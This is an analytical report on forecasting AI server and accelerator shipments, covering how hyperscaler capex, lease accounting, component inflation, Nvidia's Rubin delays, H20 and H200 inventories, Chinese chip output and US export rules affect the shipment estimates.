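Microsoft and Meta differ in how their capex figures count finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. If each company signed a 15-year finance lease on a $3 billion data center, Microsoft would add $3 billion to its capex in the quarter the lease began, while Meta would add only the principal it repaid, an average of $200 million a year. Neither company counts operating leases, which accountants treat as ordinary rent.

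Microsoft's capex guidance fell by $20 billion between April and October, but three-quarters of the drop came from an accounting change rather than weaker demand for chips. In July, Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases, which are excluded from capex. Apart from that, its spending plans had not changed.

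Microsoft was spending roughly two-thirds of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, which came to $127 billion of the earlier $190 billion figure. A forecaster who applied the same share to the new figure of $175 billion would cut the chip forecast by 8%, to $117 billion, although Microsoft still planned to buy the same equipment. To keep the forecast at $127 billion, the forecaster should have raised the share to 72%. The share did rise in the September quarter, to about 75%, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

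Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, attributes the remaining $5 billion of the drop to late deliveries of capacity that Microsoft rents from other companies. Microsoft now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*. The effect on shipments is unclear because the other companies may already have the chips and be waiting for power or a finished building. Rented capacity can also be counted twice, since the same servers may appear in the capex of the company that bought them and in Microsoft's as a lease.

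### Prepayments and construction

Payment and delivery can also fall in different quarters. If Alphabet pays $10 billion in December 2026 for servers that arrive in March 2027, the servers count toward its 2026 capex but 2027 shipments. With the assumptions above, the calculation would overestimate 2026 shipments by about 300,000 chips and underestimate 2027 shipments by the same amount. Paying after delivery has the opposite effect.

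The end of 2026 is especially sensitive to timing, because a delay of a few weeks could push a large number of chips into 2027 even if no company changes its spending plans. To meet its guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its own guidance. It spent about $51 billion in the first half, based on figures in Meta (2026), and $34.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

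Buildings have to come before the chips that go in them, so total capex can grow much faster or slower than spending on chips. Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion in the September quarter, up 30% from a year earlier. Spending on short-lived assets, which had been half of the total a year earlier, rose 95%, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. The lease change and higher memory prices explain some of that increase, but a forecaster who looked only at the growth in total capex would still have badly underestimated how much Microsoft was spending on servers. When a company begins a round of construction, capex jumps first and the chips follow a year or more later.

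### Capex forecasts rose much faster than server forecasts

TrendForce forecasts both cloud capex and AI server shipments, so its revisions show how much a change in budgets affected its shipment forecast.

| Date of forecast | Growth in AI server shipments, 2026 | Growth in cloud capex, 2026 | Companies in the capex figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 20% | Not given | Not given |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | 40% | Five in North America |
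| August 2026 | Nearly 31% | About 90% | The same five and four in China |

In its October forecast, *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth*, TrendForce also predicted that AI server revenue would grow by more than 30% in 2026. Combined with the forecast of over 20% growth in shipments, this implies about 8% more revenue per server. For 2025, TrendForce estimated that shipments would grow by 24%, which it had just lowered slightly, and revenue by almost 48%, which implies 19% more revenue per server. So in October, before the worst of the memory shortage, TrendForce expected price growth to slow in 2026.

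In January, TrendForce expected Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to increase their capital spending by 40%, and warned that part of the money would replace ordinary servers bought between 2019 and 2021. By August, it expected about 90% growth for nine companies, the original five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

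The Chinese companies didn't cause the increase in the forecast, although the two groups differ. TrendForce expected their capex to grow by a little over 80%, less than the average for all nine companies, and they accounted for only about a tenth of the total. The implied forecast for the five North American companies was therefore about 91%, up from 40% for the same five less than seven months earlier.

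With 2025 set at 100, TrendForce raised its capex forecast for these five companies from 140 to 191, or 36%, but raised its AI server forecast only from 128 to 131, or 2%. It had earlier raised the server forecast by more, from 120 to 128. This pattern makes sense if supply was the limit, because by August it was too late to order most of the equipment that could add to the year's output.

The growth forecast for 2026 can also change because the estimate for 2025 changes. If TrendForce had lowered its estimate of 2025 shipments by 3% and kept its 2026 forecast the same, growth would have risen from 28% to 32%. TrendForce attributed the August revision to stronger orders for Nvidia's racks, new custom chips at Google and Amazon, and faster deployment of Chinese chips. But without the shipment totals, outsiders can't check how much of the revision came from a change to the 2025 estimate.

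### Where the extra money went

If supply was limiting the number of servers, the extra money must have gone into higher prices, more expensive systems, buildings or other equipment. Buying a larger system increases the computing power in each server, but paying more for the same memory adds no computing capacity.

Microsoft is unusual in having said how much higher component prices add to its spending. In April, it expected capex of about $190 billion for 2026, including roughly $25 billion from those higher prices. The total was 61% more than the year before, and analysts had expected $154.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

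Microsoft's capex budget of $190 billion is 61%, or about $72 billion, more than the roughly $118 billion it spent in 2025. Higher component prices accounted for about a third of the increase, and without them capex would still have grown by 40%. Those prices could account for a larger share, up to 70%, of the $35 billion by which Microsoft's April guidance exceeded analysts' expectations.

Ignoring these higher prices could make a shipment forecast much too high. If the whole $25 billion applied to short-lived assets, Microsoft's $127 billion would buy only what $102 billion would have bought at the old prices, and a forecaster using the old prices would overestimate the amount of equipment by 25%.

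Other buyers gave less detail. S&P Global (2026) attributed Meta's higher guidance in the spring to faster investment in AI and higher component costs, without dividing the increase between them. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro*, the market research firm Dell'Oro said memory and storage prices would probably remain a major cause of capex growth in 2026. It also reported more spending on general-purpose servers and thought some customers may have bought early to avoid further price increases.

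Capex growth of 90% at the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast and AI server growth of 31% imply 45% more capex per AI server. Higher component prices added about 15% to Microsoft's budget. If they had the same effect at the other eight companies, larger systems, buildings, networking and ordinary servers would account for a further 26%. This estimate is rough because companies outside the nine also buy AI servers, and Microsoft's purchases may not be typical.

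Server sales provide separate evidence of inflation. Stolarski and colleagues found that the average price of servers without accelerators rose 33.5% in the second quarter of 2026, from about $9,800 to nearly $13,000. Nvidia's new GPUs can't have caused that increase, which server makers attributed to memory and storage prices and parts shortages. Component prices may therefore also account for much of the 43.6% rise in GPU server prices, although the designs of those servers were changing more.

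Cloud providers also said they couldn't get enough equipment. In April, Microsoft expected to be short of capacity at least through 2026, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

Supply was not completely fixed, though. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Nvidia's 2026 chip output by 77% between July 2025 and May 2026, partly because it added many older H200s. TrendForce's server count could also miss an increase in chips if each server holds more of them. The evidence supports a supply limit on the number of AI servers, but not the stronger claim that most of the extra capex went to inflation. At Microsoft, about two-thirds of the capex increase over 2025 was for something other than inflation.

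### Price and volume in Nomura's forecast for 2027

Nomura's forecast of late November 2026 makes the difference between money and machines even clearer. 杨 reports most of these figures, and the others follow from them:

| Measure | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server revenue | About $365 billion | About $886 billion | 143% |
| AI servers shipped (2026 = 100) | 100 | 154 | 54% |
| Revenue per server (2026 = 100) | 100 | 158 | 58% |
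| Nvidia NVL72 racks | 60,000 | 75,000 | 25% |
| Google TPUs | 3.8 million | 8.8 million | About 130% |

Dividing revenue growth (2.43 times) by server growth (1.54 times) gives a 58% increase in revenue per server. At 2026 prices, 54% more servers would bring in about $561 billion, so the other $325 billion comes from higher revenue per server. Nomura attributes this increase to both more advanced systems and higher prices for parts such as memory and packaging. Its figures don't separate the two, so the 58% is not a measure of inflation.

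Nomura's latest revision also changed prices more than volumes. It raised the revenue forecast by 32% but the forecast number of servers by only about 5%. An investor who saw only the new revenue figure might overestimate how much the shipment forecast had risen.

Nomura's $886 billion and TrendForce's August estimate of $886.7 billion measure different things. Nomura's figure is the revenue from AI servers sold to all customers in 2027. TrendForce's is the total capex of nine cloud companies in 2026, including buildings and ordinary servers. The similarity is a coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other.

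In 2027, TrendForce expects the nine companies' capex to rise by a little over $410 billion, to about $1.3 trillion, while Nomura expects AI server revenue to rise by about $520 billion. For both to be right, the nine companies would have to spend a much larger share of their budgets on AI servers, or other customers would have to buy a lot more. Nomura expects other customers to buy more. It thinks SpaceX/xAI, Elon Musk's rocket and AI business, and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI) could account for 55% to 60% of purchases of Nvidia's AI racks.

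### Whether buyers can keep paying

A forecast that depends on those customers also depends on whether they can raise money. If they buy 55% to 60% of the 75,000 racks Nomura expects, they will take 41,000 to 45,000. If a third of those purchases fell through because the buyers couldn't get financing or their data centers weren't finished, Nvidia would have about 14,000 racks to sell to someone else. Shipments might hardly change if other customers were still waiting, but otherwise they would fall by nearly a fifth.

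The largest cloud providers have more money, but some now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capex exceeds the cash from their operations. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its second negative quarter in a row, according to Rijo. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares. Meta's free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion in the same quarter. Microsoft's was positive and the company expects it to stay so through June 2027, although Hood said Microsoft might seek additional financing.

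Alphabet's negative free cash flow makes its position look weaker than it is. Changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes used $17.4 billion of cash that quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Cash from operations was still up 13% over the first nine months. But Alphabet plans to spend so much in the fourth quarter that its free cash flow would probably be negative even without similar changes. Its capex already equaled 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier.

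Investors became more nervous about AI companies in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Meta's had also fallen after it reported its results the week before. These declines are weak evidence about chip demand, because Alphabet's revenue and adjusted profit had missed expectations and Microsoft's shares rose the same evening after it reported faster cloud growth.

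Lower share prices can still affect later purchases by making it more expensive to raise money. After a 10.5% fall, Alphabet would have to sell about 12% more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet is large enough to keep buying chips anyway, but a neocloud that relies on outside money for most of its purchases is much less able to afford such an increase.

### How much protection a backlog gives

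Cloud companies answer these doubts by pointing to their order backlogs. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed contracts with business customers for $678 billion of revenue it had not yet recorded. It expected to record about 30% of that, or just over $200 billion, within a year. The total includes software subscriptions as well as computing, so only part of it requires new chips.

Microsoft's backlog also depends heavily on OpenAI. It had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% excluding OpenAI. Those rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or nearly a third of the total. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would simultaneously lose part of its backlog and much of its reason to buy more chips.

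All of the growth in Microsoft's backlog in the June quarter came from customers other than the developers of leading AI models. Those customers also provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June. A failure by one AI developer would hurt Microsoft's future growth much more than its current sales.

Contracts can commit AI developers to pay for computing capacity even if they don't use it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera. That averages about $6.8 billion a year, or 4% of Microsoft's 2026 capex. A contract like this protects Microsoft if Anthropic needs less computing than it expected, but not if Anthropic runs out of money.

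The cloud companies also have long-term commitments. Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments make the overall expansion harder to reverse, but they don't guarantee a particular number of chip purchases in 2027 or 2028.

Chips may be among the easiest purchases to postpone. In July, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too many data centers. She said that CPUs and GPUs have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed. It could also change the timing of much of its construction. If a company spends 75% of its capex on short-lived assets and cuts only those, a 10% cut in total capex reduces spending on them by about 13%. A backlog of customer contracts makes such a cut less likely, but chip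 orders may still be less secure than those contracts.

### Nomura's slowdown in 2028

Nomura expects AI server shipments to grow by only about 3% in 2028, after 54% in 2027, partly because it is uncertain where the machines will go. The bank tracks plans for AI data centers totaling 79.7 gigawatts of power capacity, but only about 37 gigawatts are confirmed or on schedule. The rest could run into problems with financing, permits, electricity or construction. Nomura also sees technical risks in Feynman, a later generation of Nvidia chips that needs more complicated packaging and cooling.

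Nomura's packaging forecast suggests that CoWoS will not be the main limit that year. It expects shortages of other parts to hold actual CoWoS output to 1.81 million wafers in 2027 and 2.34 million in 2028, an increase of 29%. AI server output would then grow much more slowly than CoWoS output. Larger chips or more chips in each server could explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from weaker demand, unfinished data centers or problems with the new systems.

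The 3% growth forecast for 2028 also depends on how many servers ship in 2027. If 2026 shipments are set at 100, Nomura's forecasts give 154 for 2027 and about 159 for 2028. If a tenth of the 2027 servers arrived a year late, shipments would be about 139 in 2027 and 174 in 2028. The two-year total would be the same, but growth in 2028 would be 26%.

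## Product delays and export rules

A late product or a new export rule can lower a shipment forecast even when customers' budgets haven't changed. The missing chips may ship later, customers may receive a different chip instead, or the shipments may be lost entirely. The cut looks the same in each case, so a forecaster has to check the forecasts for the older product and for the following year to tell them apart.

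### Postponed, replaced or lost

Suppose an analyst expects Nvidia to ship 2 million of a new chip and 6 million of an older one this year, and 10 million chips of all kinds next year. The analyst then cuts the new chip by half a million. The other two numbers show what kind of cut it is:

| Forecast (millions of chips) | New chip, this year | Older chip, this year | All chips, next year | Two-year total |
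|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Shipments postponed | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
| Shipments replaced | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| Shipments lost | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

Real revisions often mix these types, and a shortage makes postponement harder to judge. If Nvidia has finished the half million chips and only lacks racks for them, they add to next year's deliveries. If it never made them because the memory was late, making them will use next year's capacity. When that capacity is already full, the late chips displace others, and total deliveries over the two years fall by half a million unless Nvidia uses this year's idle capacity for the older product.

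### Late Blackwells in 2025

Blackwell's first delay came from packaging. According to Epoch AI, the new CoWoS-L method had low yields until late 2024, when Nvidia fixed the problem by changing a mask, the stencil that prints a chip's pattern. Nvidia was still selling many of its older Hopper chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s, a Hopper model, in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 330,000 the following quarter, as Blackwell took over. A forecast of total shipments that lowered Blackwell's 2024 figure without allowing for more Hoppers would probably have been too low.

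In 2025, the upgraded GB300 and B300 systems were slightly late, and the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China. TrendForce cited both in lowering its forecast of AI server growth that year to about 24%. The delay mostly pushed sales later in the year, since the B300 already made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by October.

Nvidia's H20 sales to China did not recover. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that large Chinese orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). U.S. export approval alone would therefore not have been enough to restore those shipments.

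TrendForce didn't divide its cut between the two causes, although they have different effects on 2026. Suppose it had lowered 2025 shipments from 126 to 124, with 2024 set at 100, and had previously expected 150 for 2026:

| Reason for the 2025 cut | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 126 | 150 | 19.0% |
| Shipments postponed to 2026 | 124 | 152 | 22.6% |
| Shipments lost in 2025 only | 124 | 150 | 21.0% |
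| The same loss in both years | 124 | 148 | 19.4% |

The growth rate for 2026 rises in every case, even when a market has closed for good, so a higher growth forecast after a bad year is not evidence that the missing shipments will arrive. Readers could judge whether they will only from the number of servers.

### How forecasts for Rubin fell in 2026

On January 5, 2026, Jensen Huang said that Rubin was in production and on track to reach customers in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). But reports that month said HBM4 memory was delayed by at least a quarter. TrendForce reported that all three memory makers had resubmitted samples and were still refining their designs. Nvidia denied that HBM4 production had slipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs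 higher*.

Tom's Hardware also mentioned Nvidia's plan to keep shipping Blackwell in large numbers as a possible cause. If so, Nvidia replaced Rubins with Blackwells partly by choice, not only because memory was late.

Analysts cut their Rubin forecasts over the following months. The figures come from KGI's *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) and Zhitong's *KeyBanc* (2026), which reports on the bank KeyBanc.

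| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Rubin in 2026 | Nvidia's total in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | KGI | From over 50% to below 50% of Nvidia's CoWoS allocation | Allocation little changed |
| April 6 | KeyBanc | From 2 million GPUs to 1.5 million | 60,000 racks, unchanged |
| April 8 | TrendForce | From 29% to 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs | Growth cut from 26.8% to about 26% |
| Late November | Nomura | From 2.02 million GPUs to 1.63 million | Racks cut from 62,000 to 60,000 |

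KGI, a Taiwanese brokerage, blamed SK Hynix's HBM4. It thought a redesign of the base die, the bottom layer of each memory stack, could delay shipments by about three months. KGI gave only a threshold for Rubin's share, so a fall from 51% to 49% would fit, as would one from 60% to 35%.

KGI also raised its forecast of the extra packaging capacity Nvidia could get in 2027, by up to 100,000 wafers, because it expected TSMC to use part of a planned factory for CoWoS instead of a different packaging method. This increase doesn't show that shipments were postponed, because a higher forecast for next year is evidence of postponement only if the analyst links it to this year's cut.

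KeyBanc analyst John Vinh, quoted by LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*, said SK Hynix's redesign had delayed mass production of Rubin systems from June to September. He had also heard that fewer than 30% of Micron's HBM4 stacks worked. He expected all three memory makers to qualify eventually, because Rubin needed supply from all of them.

TrendForce's revision is the clearest case of replacement. With Nvidia's 2025 shipments of high-end GPUs set at 100, its percentages give these numbers:

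| Generation | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April forecast for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 | −3.9 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 | +12.1 |
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 | −9.1 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 | −0.8 |

The additional Blackwells make up for about 94% of the decline in the other two generations. An investor who read only that Rubin's share had fallen by a quarter could have expected a much larger drop in Nvidia's shipments. Part of the change is a loss to Chinese customers, though. TrendForce cut its Hopper forecast because H200 deliveries depended on relations between the United States and China, and the additional Blackwells were probably for buyers elsewhere.

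Replacing Rubins with Blackwells can increase the number of chips Nvidia makes. By Morgan Stanley's figures, a wafer is enough to package eight Rubins or 14 Blackwell B300s. Canceling half a million Rubins would therefore free enough packaging for 875,000 B300s, which Nvidia could make if it had the dies and the older type of memory. B300s are less powerful than Rubins, so total computing capacity would rise proportionally less than the number of chips, or fall.

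KeyBanc expected Nvidia to have 650,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, enough for 5.5 million to 6 million Blackwell chips, 1.5 million Rubin chips and 1 million Hopper chips. This is consistent with Morgan Stanley's estimates of packages per wafer, by which these chips would need 618,000 to 653,000 wafers.

In July, Vinh saw another slight delay to Rubin, caused by the lid that carries heat away from the chip and, again, by SK Hynix's memory. He expected Nvidia to ship more B300s in place of the delayed Rubins, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026).

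Benzinga also wrote that KeyBanc had raised its 2027 forecast of CoWoS supply by 69%, to 1.1 million wafers. But in April KeyBanc had already forecast 840,000 for 2027, so the revision was only 31%. The 69% matches the growth from the 650,000 wafers KeyBanc expected in 2026, and confusing that growth with a revision made the revision look more than twice as large as it was.

### Why racks fell far less than Rubin chips

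Nomura's November revision cut its forecast for Rubin chips by 19% but for NVL72 racks by only 3%, mostly because the NVL72 name covers racks with either Blackwell or Rubin chips. Sixty thousand of these racks hold 4.32 million packages. Nomura's 1.63 million Rubins would fill fewer than 23,000, even if all of them went into NVL72 racks.

The 390,000 Rubins that Nomura removed from its forecast would have filled about 5,400 racks. Without replacements, the rack forecast could have fallen by 9%, to about 56,600, but Nomura cut it by only 2,000. Nvidia could fill the other 3,400 racks with Blackwells, as KeyBanc and TrendForce expected.

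Timing may explain some of them too. Nomura's chip figure is a forecast of supply, and a Rubin chip that Nvidia finishes in December can't be in a rack that ships the same month. Removing that chip from the 2026 chip forecast therefore doesn't change the 2026 rack forecast.

In KeyBanc's April figures, Vinh cut his forecast for Rubin racks from 12,000–14,000 to 6,000 but kept his total at 60,000. His forecast for other racks therefore rose from 46,000–48,000 to 54,000, with Blackwell replacing all the Rubin racks he removed. The half million Rubin chips he cut would have filled about 6,900 racks, close to the 6,000–8,000 he removed, so almost all of the chip shortfall showed up as fewer Rubin racks.

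His figures also show that chip and rack counts can differ widely during a launch. Six thousand racks hold 432,000 Rubins, less than a third of the 1.5 million he expected Nvidia to make. The rest would be in other kinds of servers or not yet installed in finished racks at the end of the year.

Nomura cut its 2026 forecast by 2,000 Nvidia racks but raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, which lifted the two-year total from 128,000 to 135,000. The 2026 cut looks like postponement, because Nomura expected some deliveries to move from late 2026 to early 2027. But postponement can explain at most 2,000 of the 9,000 racks added for 2027. EconoTimes reports that Nomura tied the higher forecast to SpaceX, which plans to expand its computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 13 gigawatts a year later. If SpaceX builds more slowly, most of the increase could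 disappear even if Nvidia delivers every postponed rack.

Much of Nomura's November cut may reflect old problems rather than a new one that month. KeyBanc had already lowered its Rubin forecast to 1.5 million in April. Nomura's later figure of 2.02 million was higher than even KeyBanc's previous forecast, and after the November cut Nomura's forecast was still above KeyBanc's April figure.

### What Nvidia reported about Rubin

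On November 17, less than two weeks before Nomura's cut, Nvidia called Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history and named CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as companies with racks already running, according to TechPowerUp. The platform brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, Kress said in the earnings call, which 财联社 translated. Large cloud providers had the racks in production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

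Rubin revenue was close to Kress's August forecast of about 20% of data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Nvidia shipped its first Rubin racks for revenue that month, slightly earlier than the September start KeyBanc had expected in the spring.

Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia gave neither the number of racks shipped nor their average price. Vinh had put the price of a Rubin rack at around $5 million. At that price, $20 billion pays for 4,000 racks, or 288,000 Rubins. The number would be higher if Nvidia receives only part of the price because another company assembles the rack, and lower if the revenue includes much equipment sold separately.

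Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. By the same method, at $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack, that is equivalent to 3,100 to 4,200 racks, though Nvidia sold some of those chips in other forms. Nvidia's claim about Rubin is clearly true in dollars, but the Rubin and Blackwell launches may have been about the same size in units.

Rubin rack shipments started fast in August, but the total for 2026 may still be below the original plan. At its recent pace of more than 1,000 racks a month, Nvidia could reasonably ship 2,000 to 4,000 between October 25 and the end of December. If it had already shipped 4,000 by October 25, the total for 2026 would be 6,000 to 8,000. That is consistent with KeyBanc's forecast of 6,000 and far below the 12,000 to 14,000 KeyBanc had expected before April.

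It also implies that Nvidia will have delivered only 430,000 to 580,000 Rubins in racks, out of the 1.63 million that Nomura expects suppliers to produce. The other million or more would be in other systems, in inventory or waiting to be installed in racks. Either Rubin deliveries will rise steeply in early 2027 or Nomura's supply estimate is still too high.

Nvidia's outlook supports the view that orders for late Rubins are postponed rather than lost. The company raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that its commitments also rose to $390 billion. Nvidia would be unlikely to do both if it expected to lose the orders. However, revenue includes price increases, so the outlook doesn't show how many racks Nvidia expects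 to deliver.

### The H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell

Export rules can block the sale of finished chips. Nvidia had a large stock of H20s when the license requirement took effect in April 2025, because it had been selling about 350,000 a quarter.

Epoch AI estimates the size of that stock from a $1.9 billion write-down of H20 inventory, less than half of the $4.5 billion that Nvidia charged in total. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch divides the write-down by the H20's production cost:

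chips in stock = inventory write-down ÷ production cost per chip

Epoch estimates that the restrictions left 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips unsold, which implies a production cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each. Dividing the inventory part of the charge by the selling price of around $12,000 would give only 160,000 chips. Using the whole $4.5 billion charge would give too many, because it also covered purchase commitments. Epoch's range agrees with separate reports of how many H20s were left unsold, which is some evidence that its production cost estimates are about right.

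These finished chips had used wafers, memory and packaging that might have gone to other accelerators. Epoch assumes that Nvidia finished most of them between February and April 2025, so their parts date mainly from the two or three months before. If each CoWoS wafer yields 27 packages, as for the similar H200, the chips took 22,000 to 26,000 wafers, or about 6% of all the CoWoS wafers Epoch thinks Nvidia used in 2025.

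A count based on capacity includes chips like these, while a count based on revenue misses them. The two differ by whatever goes into stock or has no buyer:

chips sold = chips finished − increase in stock − chips written off

Suppose Nvidia finishes 1.5 million chips in a quarter, writes off 300,000 of them and adds 200,000 to inventory. It sells 1 million, but an analyst who estimates sales from packaging capacity and yield would expect 1.5 million, even with perfect figures for both.

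Nvidia lost more shipments to China than the write-down measures. At 350,000 a quarter, it would have sold just over a million H20s there in the last three quarters of 2025. It had already built 600,000 to 700,000 of them. It had not yet made the other 350,000 to 450,000, so suppliers could use some of that capacity for other chips. An export rule therefore reduces total shipments more when it blocks the sale of finished chips than when it comes early enough to stop production.

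A write-down can also be premature. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, a chip it made for China. It reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, after it received export licenses and sold some of the chips. By cost, 45% of the shipments that had seemed lost were only delayed.

### The H200s in stock at the end of 2025

Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once the US government allowed it. If it couldn't, Nvidia could still sell them in other countries because the H200, unlike the H20, is a standard product with buyers there.

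Epoch values the H200s at $3,480 each, or about $2.45 billion in total. That is more than a quarter of the $8.8 billion of finished goods Nvidia reported in January 2026. Epoch subtracts this amount before estimating how many Blackwells were in stock. Otherwise, at a production cost of $6,400 per Blackwell, the model would overcount them by about 380,000.

It also spreads the H200s' production over all of 2025, with 45% in the third quarter, since Nvidia would not have built so many in the last weeks of the year while Blackwell was taking over the production lines. The timing is largely a guess, and it affects which quarter seems to have had a shortage but not the year's chip total.

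Because of this stock, shipments in 2026 could exceed production. A forecast based only on chips packaged that year would miss up to 700,000 H200s. But assuming that China would buy all of them might also have been wrong. TrendForce lowered its forecast of Hopper's share of shipments in April because those sales were uncertain, and in November Nvidia included no Chinese data center compute revenue in its outlook for the next quarter.

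Demand elsewhere makes it less likely that the H200s will stay unsold. In the November call that 财联社 translated, Kress said customers had renewed rental contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Customers who pay that much for older chips would probably buy new H200s if Nvidia offered them. The number of H200s Nvidia has sold since January is not public.

### Estimates of Chinese production

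Chinese chips can replace shipments that Nvidia loses in China, offsetting some of the loss in the world total. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (DIGITIMES, 2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025 and an increase of 1.22 million. Nvidia had been selling H20s at a rate of 1.4 million a year, so the increase is nearly as large in units as the market it lost, though not all of it replaces H20s.

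DIGITIMES expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to take more than half of the domestic market. If that share applies to the 2.123 million, Huawei would ship at least 1.06 million. Estimates of its earlier production vary widely:

- For 2024, the Financial Times reported output of about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, Huawei's main AI chip at the time.
- For 2025, the same report gave a plan for 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 of the newer 910C.
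- In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year.
- DIGITIMES's total for 2025 would give Huawei 450,000 if it had half of Chinese shipments. Subtracting Cambricon's roughly 110,000 leaves at most 790,000 for Huawei and all the others.

Some of these figures may conflict less than they seem to. Kessler estimated production capacity, while DIGITIMES estimates shipments, which can include chips made from dies that Huawei already had in stock. Each 910C also contains two processor dies, so a count of dies will be higher than a count of packages. Even so, to reach a million in 2026, output would have to grow fivefold from a 2025 figure of 200,000, but only a little over twofold from 450,000.

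According to the methodology for Epoch AI's chip sales data, its Huawei figure combines estimates from other analysts. The figure will therefore share their errors and can't settle the question independently.

DIGITIMES names low yields on advanced processors and an unreliable supply of HBM as limits on Chinese output. Memory could be a serious limit. If all 2.123 million chips in its forecast had eight HBM stacks each, they would need about 17 million. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would cover 875,000 chips. Many Chinese accelerators need less memory, but the forecast still depends on other stockpiles or new supply from Chinese memory makers.

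DIGITIMES also mentions CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes it hard for developers to switch to another company's chips. This limits demand for those chips more than their supply. If the H20 disappears, Chinese buyers have more reason to switch, but their purchases of domestic chips can grow only as fast as Chinese factories can make working ones.

DIGITIMES puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13%, which implies worldwide shipments of roughly 16 million high-end accelerators in 2026. A world forecast that left out these vendors would be more than 2 million chips too low. The error in computing power would probably be proportionally smaller, since US rules and low yields have kept Chinese companies from making chips as powerful as Nvidia's best.

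### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month. Nvidia then asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, EconoTimes reported on November 28.

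Nvidia's November outlook may not fully reflect the rule. Nvidia assumed no data center compute revenue from China, but a data center in Southeast Asia can buy chips for Chinese users without being a customer in China. Nvidia may therefore have expected some sales in Southeast Asia that now need a license.

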